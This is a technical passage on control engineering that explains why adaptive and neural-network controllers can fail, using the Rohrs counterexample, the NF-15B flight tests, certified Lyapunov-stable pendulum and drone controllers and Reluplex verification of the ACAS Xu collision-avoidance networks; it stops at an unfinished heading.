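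To see why the assumption matters, follow the error through the controller. Let e be the difference between the plant's output and the reference model's, and let w be a measured signal that one of the parameters multiplies. The adaptation law multiplies e by w and integrates the product to get the change in the parameter. The controller then multiplies the parameter by w again to produce its command. Apart from signs and constants, the error therefore passes through

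G(e) = w(t) · ∫ w(τ) e(τ) dτ

Suppose both signals contain an oscillation of the same frequency, for example w = 1 + sin ωt and e = a sin ωt. Their product contains a·sin² ωt, which is never negative and averages a/2. The integral therefore grows like at/2, and the final multiplication gives an oscillation whose size grows in proportion to time. Measured by signal energy over a period T, the output is about T/2 times as large as the input, or about 5 times after 10 seconds and 500 times after 1,000 seconds. This ratio grows without limit, so the block has infinite gain and the small-gain theorem does not apply.

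The older proofs avoided this problem by using phase instead of gain. The integral of e·G(e) over time equals half the square of ∫we, which is never negative, and engineers call a block with this property *passive*. A passive block does not destabilize a feedback loop at any gain, as long as the rest of the loop never delays an oscillation by more than 90 degrees. A designer who knows the relative degree can arrange that. But with enough unmodelled lags, the delay reaches 180 degrees at some frequency. The correction then arrives half a cycle late and adds to the error, and the growing gain makes the error worse.

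Rohrs and colleagues tested this on a simulated plant with the transfer function

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The designer knows about the slow first factor, which has a time constant of one second. The unmodelled second factor is fast and well damped, so an engineer might reasonably leave it out. The whole plant delays an oscillation by 180 degrees at 16.1 radians per second, about 2.6 cycles per second. The controller's command is u = k_r·r + k_y·y, where r is the reference and y is the measured output. The parameters start at k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, and the loop is stable at these values.

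| Reference r | Disturbance in the measured output | Result in the simulated time plotted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 s |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability in 20 s |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable within 72 s |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | unstable within 560 s |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | unstable within 1,120 s |

The phase lag causes the failure at 16.1 radians per second. The runs with a constant disturbance and with a disturbance at 8 radians per second fail through *parameter drift*. A disturbance that the controller cannot remove leaves a lasting error, which the law keeps integrating, so k_y moves steadily away from its starting value. A fixed k_y below about −17 makes the loop unstable, although without the second factor the loop would be stable however far k_y fell. On a plant with less well damped fast dynamics, a disturbance of only 0.1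 sin 8t was enough to cause failure.

The simple controller from the start of this section shows how the drift can look like improvement. Suppose the plant is x′ = x + u + d with a constant disturbance d of 0.5, the slope k starts at 3, and commands take effect 0.15 units of time late. The state settles near 0.5/(k − 1), which is never zero, so k keeps rising. The error shrinks from 0.25 to less than 0.06, and the controller seems to be improving. After about 900 units of time, k approaches 10, the highest value that this delay allows, and the loop begins to oscillate with growing size. The loop cannot recover because k never falls. Halving the disturbance only makes the process take four times as long. Rohrs and colleagues found the same inverse-square relation in their system.

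The loop can handle a disturbance well for a long time even though its response to that disturbance is not bounded, so a short test of any kind is weak evidence that an adaptive loop is stable. For the same reason, filtering the disturbance only delays the instability.

### The replies, and what each repair restores

In an earlier version of their paper with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence in practical designs. The published paper limits this conclusion to the algorithms as they stood in the literature. It allows their use where a backup controller known to be stable, or some other safety net, can take over.

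Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, replied in a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues. He accepted the simulations but thought that infinite gain was not the whole explanation. He thought the main trouble was that a constant reference carries too little information. For the plant's output to equal a constant reference, k_r and k_y need only add up to 0.5. The starting values nearly do. The pairs 10.5 and −10, and 17.5 and −17, do so exactly, and the last pair is at the edge of instability. Because the data do not show which pair is right, a disturbance can push the parameters along the line of pairs that add up to 0.5.

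A sinusoidal reference would determine both parameters, because the controller must then match the size and timing of the response. Engineers call such a signal *persistently exciting*. Rohrs and colleagues trace this remedy to a 1982 paper by Brian Anderson. With enough excitation, the ideal adaptive loop converges exponentially and so tolerates some modelling error and disturbance, though Rohrs and colleagues warn that the tolerable amount may be extremely small. The signal must also be slow enough not to excite the unmodelled dynamics and large enough to outweigh the disturbance, which may mean deliberately shaking an aircraft. Åström instead suggests monitoring the signals and switching adaptation off when they carry too little information, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Anderson's 2005 review, *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and Their Resolution*, discusses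 the counterexample alongside several adaptive methods that seemed sound and then failed.

Other repairs change the adaptation law itself, and the simple example, with its delay of 0.15, shows what they cost.

A *dead zone* stops the adaptation while the error is small. If k rises only when |x| exceeds 0.1, a disturbance of 0.5 takes the slope to 6, where it stops, safely below 10. This keeps the signals bounded if the designer has a correct limit on the disturbance. A disturbance of 1 would take the slope towards 11, and the loop would again become unstable.

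*Leakage* makes the parameter decay towards zero unless the error keeps pushing it up. With k′ = x² − 0.01k, a disturbance of 0.5 holds the slope at about 3.6. The law contains no hard limit on the disturbance, but the controller loses accuracy. Without any disturbance, the slope decays until it is barely large enough to hold the plant, and the state settles 0.1 from its target instead of reaching it.

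*Parameter projection* keeps the parameters within a range chosen beforehand. If k may not exceed 6, no disturbance can make it drift to 10. But if the plant is x′ = 7x + u, no permitted k can stabilise it. The designer therefore has to know roughly which plants the controller will be used on. The term that pulls back large parameters in the redesigned X-15 controller has a similar effect. Dydek and colleagues take it from a 1982 paper by Kreisselmeier and Narendra on adaptive control with bounded disturbances.

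Each of these repairs restores a bound on the error by adding an assumption about the size of the disturbance, the information in the signals or the range of possible plants.

### Why a neural network's guarantee covers only a region

So far the unknown part of the plant has been a few numbers. A neural adaptive controller handles an unknown function, and it changes the network's weights during operation, unlike a network whose weights are fixed before deployment. Let the plant be x′ = f(x) + u, where nobody knows f. The usual proof writes

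f(x) = W·φ(x) + ε(x)

Here φ(x) is a fixed list of functions that the network computes, W is the best possible set of weights, and ε is the error that remains even with those weights. Approximation theorems for neural networks guarantee a small ε only on a *compact set*, here a closed and bounded range of states such as |x| ≤ 1. They give no limit on ε outside that range.

The controller does not have W, so it uses its current weights Ŵ and adjusts them with a law that includes leakage:

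u = −2x − Ŵ·φ(x), Ŵ′ = γ(x·φ(x) − σŴ)

The number γ sets the speed of adaptation and σ the strength of the leakage. For a Lyapunov function, take V = x²/2 + |W − Ŵ|²/(2γ), which combines the error in the state with the error in the weights. If ε is at most E, some algebra gives, for as long as the state stays in the range,

V′ ≤ −λV + c

where λ is the smaller of 2 and γσ, and c = E²/4 + σ|W|²/2. The constant c is the price of imperfection. Without it V would fall to zero, but with it V is certain to fall only while it is above c/λ. The state therefore ends up within a band around the target and need not reach it. Control theorists call this *ultimate boundedness*.

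Suppose E = 0.2, |W| = 1, σ = 0.1 and γ = 20. Then λ = 2 and c = 0.06, and the state ends within 0.245 of zero. But the inequality holds only for |x| ≤ 1, so the guarantee covers only starts with V below 0.5, which keep the state in that range. If all the weights start at zero, these are the starting states within about 0.97 of zero. The proof does not cover a start at 1.2, because the network's error there could be any size.

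This is why proofs for neural adaptive controllers usually show only that the error stays bounded, and only for initial states inside some region. The calculation also needs values for E and |W|, which are hard to justify when f is unknown.

Adapting faster tightens the bound. The same formula gives a band of 0.77 with γ = 2, much wider than with γ = 20. But quickly changing weights, like a steeper slope, are more likely to interact with the lags and rate limits that the equation omits.

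### The NF-15B flights

In the 2000s, NASA tested a neural adaptive controller on a piloted aircraft, the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter with small extra wings, or *canards*, ahead of its main ones. The controller used a stored model of the aircraft to calculate how the control surfaces should move to produce a desired motion. A neural network added a correction based on the difference between the desired and actual motion, and adjusted that correction during the flight.

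Engineers simulated damage in software so that the pilot could cancel it at once. One simulated failure froze one of the two horizontal tail surfaces, or *stabilators*, which makes the aircraft roll when the pilot commands only pitch, because only the other stabilator moves. Another changed how the canards responded to the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, which altered the aircraft's natural stability.

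NASA relied on a limiter, rather than a stability proof, to keep the network safe. The limiter kept the network's correction within a range that could shift only slowly. If the correction stayed at the limit for too long, the aircraft went back to its conventional controller. Such a limiter restricts the effect of a sudden network failure, but it also restricts how much the network can compensate for sudden damage to the aircraft.

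John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported the frozen-stabilator tests in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project with Adaptation to a Simulated Stabilator Failure* (2007). Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, both with and without adaptation. The task requires small, precise corrections. With adaptation on, the pitch response generally improved, but in roll the aircraft tended towards *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot's corrections arrive late and reinforce the motion they are meant to stop.

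In formation flight the pilot closes another loop around the aircraft and its controller, and the proof above does not model the pilot. A network can therefore reduce the error in its own equation and still make the aircraft harder to fly. Engineers had also chosen the failures beforehand, so the result is fair evidence that the adaptation can help with a frozen stabilator, but weaker evidence about other kinds of damage.

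NASA later chose a much simpler form of adaptation for the Space Launch System, its heavy rocket. A fixed controller steers the rocket, and an adaptive part adjusts the overall gain, which sets how strongly the controller responds. According to NASA, the adaptive part raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when the signals contain unwanted oscillation. The second rule resembles the MH-96's, but the designers tied the new system directly to the classical stability margins of the fixed controller. In 2013, before any rocket flew with the software, they tested it on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's slow pitching motion on more than 100 simulated ascents, including extreme cases.

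## Neural-network pendulum controllers with proofs of stability

Once training ends and the weights are fixed, a network is a long but ordinary formula. The closed loop is then an equation that does not change during operation, unlike a loop with an adaptive network, so a computer can search for a proof that it is stable. Researchers often try new methods on an *inverted pendulum*, a rod that falls over unless a motor at its lower end balances it upright. Its state is two numbers, the angle θ from upright and the rate at which θ changes, but the task is hard when the motor is weak.

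Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use a rod half a metre long with a mass of 0.15 kg. With their numbers filled in, it obeys

0.0375 θ″ = 0.736 sin θ − 0.5 θ′ + u

The terms on the right are the torques from gravity, friction and the motor, in newton metres. The motor's torque u cannot exceed 0.7, so the motor is slightly too weak to hold the rod horizontal.

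### Why a high average score is weak evidence

Reinforcement learning scores a controller by its *return*, the total reward it collects in a run, usually averaged over many random starts. For this pendulum, a good average can hide starts from which the controller fails. Suppose a controller balances well near the top and pushes towards the top with full torque from everywhere else. If the rod starts at rest at 71 degrees, the motor slowly lifts it back. If it starts at 73 degrees, gravity overcomes the motor, and the rod sinks to 108 degrees, where gravity's torque is down to 0.7 again, and stays there forever with the motor at full torque. If the test runs start at rest anywhere within 75 degrees of the top, this controller succeeds from 96 percent of the starts.

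In 2023, Jacek Cyranka, Kevin Church and Jean-Philippe Lessard studied controllers trained on simple reinforcement-learning benchmarks in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*. Typical controllers with a high mean return still had many persistent low-return trajectories, and simpler controllers had more of them. They searched for these trajectories systematically, then used computer-assisted proofs to show that the trajectories exist and are not produced by rounding errors in a simulation. Some were periodic orbits, which repeat forever.

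An adversary or chance could put the plant on one of these trajectories. A proof that the plant returns to the target from every starting state in some region rules out such trajectories, but only for starts in that region.

### Bounding each neuron with two straight lines

Yin and colleagues first separate the network's linear operations from its nonlinear ones. Each neuron takes a weighted sum v of its inputs and applies a fixed curve, its *activation function* (here tanh), to give an output w. The sums and the final step from the last neurons to the command are linear, so the network's only nonlinear equations are w = tanh(v), one for each neuron.

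A plant with one state and a network with one neuron are enough to show the rest. Let x⁺ be the state one time step after x, and let

x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.5w, with w = tanh(x)

Without control, a deviation grows by 10 percent per step. The proof now forgets the exact shape of tanh and keeps only two straight lines through zero that enclose it. Control theorists call the space between such lines a *sector*. For x between −2 and 2, the curve lies between the lines with slopes tanh(2)/2 = 0.482 and 1, which is the same as saying that

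(w − 0.482x)(x − w) ≥ 0

Take V = x² as the Lyapunov function. Its change in one step is (1.1x − 0.5w)² − x². Adding 0.7 times the sector product gives

−0.127x² − 0.063xw − 0.45w²

This is negative for all x and w that are not both zero. The sector product is never negative for the real neuron, so the change in V must be negative. Because V falls, the state never leaves the range in which the sector holds, and every trajectory that starts between −2 and 2 returns to zero.

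The proof needs the limited range because, over all x, the lower line has slope 0 and the sector includes w = 0, a controller that does nothing. The plant diverges under that controller, so no multiplier can make the proof work. In this example, the proof works for any range up to just below 5. At x = 5 the largest possible push, 0.5, only balances the growth, so the method finds essentially the whole region of attraction.

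For a full network, Yin and colleagues use V = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix to be found, and require

V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

Each neuron i has its own slopes αᵢ and βᵢ and its own multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0. This form assumes that the target is at zero. The left side is quadratic in the state and the neuron outputs, so the requirement is a condition on a single matrix. P and the multipliers enter that condition linearly, so the problem is a *semidefinite program*, which standard software can solve. A second matrix condition keeps the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 inside the range where the sectors hold. The solver searches for the largest such ellipsoid, which is the certified part of the region of attraction.

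The designer chooses the range of inputs to the first layer, and interval arithmetic gives the ranges for the later layers. A wide range allows a large ellipsoid but makes the sectors loose, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying many ranges and keeping the best. The method becomes more conservative with many neurons, because it treats each neuron's sector separately and so allows for combinations of outputs that the network can never produce.

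### How unmodelled dynamics enter the proof

The same method works for parts of the plant that the designer does not know exactly. Yin and colleagues put everything uncertain into a block Δ and assume only that its input and output satisfy a quadratic inequality. The inequality can be a sum over time, which they call an *integral quadratic constraint*, and it can then describe delays and lags, whose output depends on past inputs. The inequality is added to the matrix condition as another term, as the inequalities for the neurons were.

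In the one-neuron example, suppose the actuator delivers between 90 and 110 percent of the command. The weakest push is then 0.45, and the edge of the guaranteed region moves from 5 to 4.5.

For the pendulum, Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network with two layers of 32 neurons. Their method needs a linear plant, so they treated the difference θ − sin θ as part of Δ. For angles up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees), this difference is at most 8.7 percent of θ. They also limited the inputs of the first layer to ±0.1. The certified ellipse lies inside both limits.

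Between −0.1 and 0.1, tanh differs from a straight line by at most 0.3 percent, so the network's first layer is almost linear throughout the certified region. The proof therefore covers the network where it behaves most like a classical controller and does not cover its behavior at 60 degrees.

In the second example from Yin and colleagues, the controller keeps a car in its lane at 28 m/s (about 100 km/h). The system has four state variables, and steering is limited to 30 degrees. Δ adds an unknown linear response to the steering command, with a gain of at most 0.1. Adding a constraint that relates a neuron's output at one step to its output at the next gave a larger certified region than sector constraints alone. The determinant used to measure the region rose from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant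 itself as they describe, so the region's volume grew by a factor of about 1.9.

The network was trained on bends with radii down to 200 metres, but the proof assumes a straight road. A bend acts on the car as a lasting disturbance, and the certificate shows a return to equilibrium only when there is no such disturbance.

### Learning the Lyapunov function together with the controller

Two straight lines describe a neuron only crudely. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) leaves the network as it is and trains a Lyapunov function together with the controller. This function, which can itself be a network, is built to be zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever its weights, so the proof only has to show that it decreases as the system moves.

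During training, a search that takes little compute looks for *counterexamples*, states at which V does not decrease. It starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse. Training then adjusts both networks to remove the violations, and the cycle repeats. When the search no longer finds any, a separate program, the *verifier*, attempts the proof.

The verifier that Yang and colleagues use, α,β-CROWN, calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole box of inputs. In the one-neuron example, when x is between 0.5 and 1, tanh(x) lies between 0.462 and 0.762, so x⁺ is at most 1.1 − 0.231 = 0.869, and V after the step is at most 0.755. But V before the step may be as low as 0.25, so this bound does not prove a decrease. The bound is loose because it combines the largest x with the smallest tanh(x), which never occur together. Splitting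 the interval in half is not enough, but with four equal pieces, the bounds prove a decrease on every piece. α,β-CROWN uses tighter bounds than these, but it also splits the box wherever they are too loose.

Near the target, V and its decrease both shrink to zero, so no finite number of pieces is enough for such simple bounds. Verification methods therefore need to handle this area separately. Hu and colleagues use the plant's linear approximation close to the levitated ball's resting point and the general-purpose solver dReal for the rest of the region.

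The guarantee for a box usually covers only a set V ≤ c inside it. Yang and colleagues enlarge this set by also proving that the next state stays in the box. They require that, for every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, which puts the state outside the certified region, or V falls by a fixed fraction and the next state is in the box. In a small example with two state variables, the certified region grows from a circle to the square around it, which is 27 percent larger.

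They also handle *output feedback*, in which the controller receives only part of the state, such as the pendulum's angle but not its speed. A second network, the *observer*, then estimates the full state. The proof must also cover the errors in that estimate, which doubles the number of variables.

| System and measurements | Variables in the proof | Box in which the proof looks for a region | Verification time |
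| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, full state | 2 | ±12 rad, ±12 rad/s | 33 s |
| Car following a path, full state | 2 | ±3 in both variables | 39 s |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | ±72°, ±1.3 rad/s, and estimation errors a quarter as large | 94 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane, full state | 6 | ±0.75 m in both directions, ±90°, ±4 m/s, ±3 rad/s | 1.1 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane, six laser rays | 8 | ±0.1 m in height, ±36°, ±0.2 m/s, ±0.6 rad/s, and errors half as large | 8.9 hours |

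The controllers are tiny, with two to four layers of eight neurons each. In the pendulum task where the controller receives only the angle, the motor's maximum torque is a third of gravity's largest torque. If the rod starts at rest, the motor can lift it directly to upright only from within about 19 degrees of that position.

Simplifying assumptions also make the observer's task easier. Yang and colleagues assume that the only uncertainty is in the initial estimate, so the sensors have no noise. The drone's laser rays measure the distance to perfectly flat ground.

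### What a verifier cannot check

Yang and colleagues found an error in earlier work on a six-variable model of an aircraft that takes off vertically. The programmers of that work meant the check to skip only states very close to the target, where every variable is below 0.1. The code instead skipped every state where at least one variable was below 0.1, which is about 47 percent of the box by volume. After the programmers corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could not train a controller for this aircraft with it.

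Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, report a different error in two other methods. Both methods' controllers failed to output the command that would keep the system at rest at the target, so the system could not converge there as claimed.

A verifier works on the equations and region it is given. In the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the user supplies the plant, the controller and the Lyapunov function as program modules, then states the condition to prove. This makes proofs easier to attempt and lets others repeat them, which is how these errors came to light. But no step of the procedure compares the plant module with a real plant.

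### Larger regions and faster proofs since 2024

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train the controller to reduce bounds that the verifier computes over small boxes of states, and they split the boxes that remain difficult. Older methods correct the controller at individual bad states, which can leave a network that is stable but hard to verify. With the new training, the proof for the laser-guided drone took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9 and covered a region 164 times larger. For the drone with full state measurements, it took 49 seconds instead of 1.1 hours and covered a region 16 times larger.

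Li and colleagues work in continuous time, where V must decrease at every instant, not just between steps. They train on samples from inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, and enlarge the box when trajectories leave it and then return. For a *cart-pole*, a pendulum on a moving cart with four state variables, their region was more than 330 times as large as the best previous one. They verified a pendulum controller in about 4 seconds, compared with 25 minutes using dReal.

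Their proofs are weaker for systems with more than four variables. The full proof for the cart-pole, which has four, took 21 hours. For a drone in a vertical plane, with six variables, they proved only that trajectories cannot leave a certain set, and that took 58 hours. For a drone in three dimensions, with twelve variables, they ran more than a million random trajectories, all of which reached the target. If the starts are independent, a million successes make it unlikely that more than about three starts in a million fail, but this statistical evidence would not rule out a rare bad trajectory like those that Cyranka and his colleagues looked for. Searches often still found states where the learned Lyapunov function did not decrease, so it could not have proved stability.

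Three papers from 2026 extend earlier results for problems of moderate size. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* proves stability under disturbances up to a bound that may depend on the state, and demonstrates this on six systems. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* extends the certified region beyond the box used in training, without retraining. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* addresses output feedback for plants whose dynamics are not known exactly. It also outlines how to train a controller with memory on sampled states and then prove stability with matrix inequalities.

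### Networks that are stable by construction

An attempt to prove stability after training can fail, and the designer must then train the network again. The alternative is to restrict training to networks that cannot destabilise the control loop.

The simplest restriction limits the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the most that a change in its input can be multiplied in its output. Multiplying the layers' limits together gives a limit for the whole network. The small-gain theorem then proves stability if this limit is low enough for the plant's gain. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on that gain, but a pendulum has no finite gain until something stabilises it. The theorem's condition is also as strict here as it was for the cruise control.

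The *Youla parameterisation* makes better use of a model. The controller runs a copy of the plant model beside the real plant, gives both the same commands and passes only the difference between their outputs to the network. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = 0.5x + u + d, with d the disturbance, and the copy is z⁺ = 0.5z + u. The difference r = x − z then obeys

r⁺ = 0.5r + d

The command cancels out, so the network's output cannot affect its input, r. This leaves no feedback loop that could become unstable, so any stable network can be used, however large its gain.

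If the real plant is x⁺ = 0.6x + u + d, the difference obeys r⁺ = 0.5r + 0.1x + d. It now depends on x, which restores the feedback loop and makes the Lipschitz constant L matter. A command of size 1 can move x by up to 2.5, and x can move r by up to 0.2 times the size of x, so a trip around the loop multiplies a signal by at most 0.5L. The loop is guaranteed to be stable if L is below 2. The designer needs a model of the plant and, for a guarantee on the real plant, a limit on the model's error. An unstable plant such as the pendulum first needs a conventional stabilising controller, whose commands the network then adjusts.

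*Recurrent equilibrium networks* suit this scheme. They have memory, and at each moment they compute their neurons' outputs by solving an equation in which those outputs appear on both sides. Designers can express the weights in terms of free parameters so that any parameter values give a stable network with a chosen Lipschitz constant. They can then train the network by ordinary methods without repeating a proof after each step.

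### Projecting onto controllers with a certified margin

Aviation regulators already ask for *stability margins*, which state how much the plant may change before the loop becomes unstable. The gain margin covers a change in the strength of the commands and the phase margin covers a delay. A loop can have large values of both and still fail if strength and delay change slightly at the same time. The *disk margin* allows for both together. In its symmetric form, it lets the plant multiply each command by any factor

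(1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), with |δ| < α

where δ is a complex number, so that the factor can represent a delay as well as a change in strength. With α = 2/3, the strength may halve or double, or the phase may shift by 37 degrees.

*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, by Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, alternates two steps. A reinforcement-learning step improves the reward but may reduce the stability margin. If the margin can no longer be certified, a semidefinite program replaces the network with a nearby one whose margin can be certified. The matrix condition resembles the one that Yin and colleagues use, with another block for the allowed variation of the plant. The method needs a linear model of the plant, with constraints on any nonlinear parts. Training can use a simulator that is more detailed than the model in the proof, and Junnarkar and colleagues try this on a simulated flexible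 rod on a cart.

Their sectors hold for inputs of any size, so the certificate covers every starting state. Limited commands cannot stabilise an unstable plant from every starting state, but part of their controller is linear, so its commands have no limit. A real motor does have a limit, and when it saturates it delivers less than the command, which amounts to a loss of strength. A margin that lets the strength fall by half covers commands up to nearly twice what the motor can deliver, but the certificate does not guarantee that commands stay below that level.

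### Keeping close to a trusted controller

Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems through Keep-Close Approach*, compare a plant controlled by a neural network with an ideal plant controlled by a conventional controller that engineers already trust. They ask how far the first plant can move away from the second if both start in the same state.

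The analysis divides the difference between the two commands into the network's reaction to the gap between the two plants, which depends on the network's slope, and the network's error at the reference plant's own measurements. The unstable plant x′ = x + u, with the trusted controller u = −3x, again serves as an example. If the network has the same slope but its output is off by up to 0.1, the gap e between the plants obeys e′ = −2e + (up to 0.1) and never exceeds 0.05. If the network's slope may be anywhere between −2 and −4, the bound doubles to 0.1. A network can therefore imitate the commands well and still let its plant stray from the reference plant if its slopes are wrong.

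Zenati and colleagues allow for unmodelled dynamics as well and calculate two worst-case bounds. With y the output of the real loop and ŷ that of the reference, they are

‖y − ŷ‖₂ / √(‖y‖₂² + ‖ŷ‖₂²) ≤ γ and ‖y − ŷ‖∞ / √(‖y‖₂² + ‖ŷ‖₂²) ≤ σ

Here ‖·‖₂ is the square root of a signal's energy over its whole duration, and ‖·‖∞ is the signal's peak. Tests of the method covered a one-joint robot arm and guidance for a simulated Apollo lander.

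The left ratio is exactly 1 when the real plant does not move at all (y is zero throughout), and it cannot exceed 1.41 for any pair of signals, so a bound is informative only if γ is well below 1. The right ratio compares a peak with a quantity that grows over the run, so for the same σ, a longer manoeuvre allows a larger momentary error. An engineer who needs a limit in metres must also know how large the signals are. The comparison is useful in practice because it covers the whole movement, including a lander's descent, and not only the final return to rest. However, any fault in the trusted controller carries over into the comparison.

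### Larger disturbances, changed plants and more state variables

What each method must know about the plant decides much of how it fares when conditions change.

| Method | What the designer must know about the plant | Starting states covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sector constraints | a linear model, and constraints on everything the model leaves out | an ellipsoid around the target |
| Learned Lyapunov function | the equations of the plant and its sensors | a region inside a chosen box |
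| Lipschitz limit alone | that the plant is stable, and an upper limit on its gain | all |
| Youla parameterisation | a model of a stable or stabilised plant, and a limit on the model's error | all, for a linear plant |
| Projection onto a disk margin | a linear model, and how far the plant's response to commands may vary | all, if commands have no limit |
| Keep-close | a linear model, a constraint on the uncertainty, and a trusted controller | those from which the trusted loop works |

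Pendulums often recover from starts outside the certified region. Yang and colleagues saw their angle-only pendulum return from many such starts when they gave it a stronger motor, and Hu and colleagues found that their Lyapunov function also decreases outside the certified region. The edge of a certified region is therefore mostly a limit of the proof method. But it doesn't show where the controller actually begins to fail, and for the pendulum with the 0.7 newton metre motor, starts at 71 and 73 degrees lead to opposite outcomes.

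Lasting disturbances are a more serious gap, because most of these certificates assume that the plant starts away from its target and is not disturbed afterward. The one-neuron loop returns to zero from any start within 5 of it. But with a push of 0.31 at every step, it diverges even when it starts at zero, because the controller's correction never exceeds the plant's growth by more than 0.303. As with Sontag's example, only a proof that includes the disturbance applies to such a push, and the 2026 work on robust Lyapunov functions provides one.

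The region also shrinks when the plant changes. If the state of the one-neuron plant grows by 30 percent per step instead of 10, the edge moves from 5 to 1.5. Work on learned Lyapunov functions usually doesn't state how much change is allowed. Shi and colleagues, for example, assume that the dynamics are known. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), an early version of the approach, proved stability for a neural-network approximation of a drone and then simulated the original equations from 10,000 starts. The network stabilised the drone from more of these starts than a standard linear controller did. The simulations are good evidence that the approximation was close enough, but they are not part of the proof.

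The sector method and the disk margin allow for a stated amount of uncertainty, which can cover a worn actuator that responds 8 percent too weakly. They do not cover a sensor with a constant offset, because their constraints require an uncertain part to produce no output when it receives no input, and the offset is present even when the plant is at rest.

The number of state variables limits each method differently. Dividing each variable's range into four pieces was enough for the simple bounds above, but the same grid has 4,096 boxes with six variables and almost 17 million with twelve. Verifiers split boxes only where necessary, but the 2026 work on robust Lyapunov functions still reports that the computation they need grows rapidly with the number of variables. Yang and colleagues name camera images, with their thousands of measurements, as a goal for later research.

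Matrix inequalities grow more slowly, but making them less conservative takes much more computation. In the lane-keeping example, the extra constraint adds one variable for each of the 64 neurons, so the matrix P grows from 10 unknown entries to at least 2,346. Networks that are stable by construction avoid the search for P and can be much larger, but the difficulty is then bounding the error in the plant model.

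## ACAS Xu: checking every input of a collision-avoidance network

The designers of a collision-avoidance system have to show that two aircraft never come too close. A proof of stability does not fit this task, because the system has no resting point to which it should return the aircraft. ACAS Xu is one such system, for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it takes measurements of its own aircraft (the *ownship*) and of one nearby aircraft (the *intruder*) and issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that the ownship need not turn. The other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

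The developers of ACAS Xu worked out the best advisory for each situation beforehand and stored the results in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*), which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce it. An early prototype uses 45 networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

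The advisory depends on seven quantities:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction to the intruder
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the speed of the ownship
- the speed of the intruder
- the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically
- the previous advisory

ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has 300 neurons in six layers, with about 13,000 adjustable numbers. It gives every advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

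A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also produces an output for every value between them. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, and Katz and colleagues point out that no number of such tests can rule out a fault between the tested points. But because the network has only five inputs, an engineer can specify a range for each one, and a verifier can check every combination of values within those ranges.

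### How Reluplex covers a whole box

Each neuron in these networks is a *ReLU*, which either passes a positive number on unchanged (active) or replaces a negative one with zero (inactive). Once we fix the state of every neuron, the network is a linear formula, and standard linear programming can decide whether any input in the box breaks a given rule. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

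Most of these combinations never need checking, as a network with two neurons shows. Let the input x lie between 0 and 2, and let

a = max(0, x + 1), b = max(0, x − 1), y = a − 2b

We want to check whether the output y can exceed 2.5. The first neuron is always active, because x + 1 is at least 1. Bounding the neurons separately gives a ≤ 3 and b ≥ 0, so y ≤ 3, which is too loose to rule out values above 2.5. We therefore split on the second neuron. If it is inactive, then x ≤ 1 and y = x + 1 ≤ 2. If it is active, then x ≥ 1 and y = 3 − x ≤ 2. These two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2.5. If the limit were 1.8 instead, the inactive case would produce a counterexample, such as x = 0.9 with y = 1.9.

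Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks the rule. It lets neurons temporarily have values that do not match their inputs, then repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits the search into two cases, one for each of a neuron's two states, only after it has repaired that neuron five times. Each split tightens the bounds on other neurons, and after splits on about 10 percent of the neurons, the bounds often determined the states of all the others. The search ends with a counterexample or a proof that none exists, unless it runs out of time.

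One rule is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. Reluplex proved that all 42 networks to which the rule applied obey it, taking about eight hours in total.

Another rule is that "clear of conflict" must never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. Katz and colleagues then judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Recognising that the rule was at fault required knowledge of the system.

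### How far verifiers have scaled

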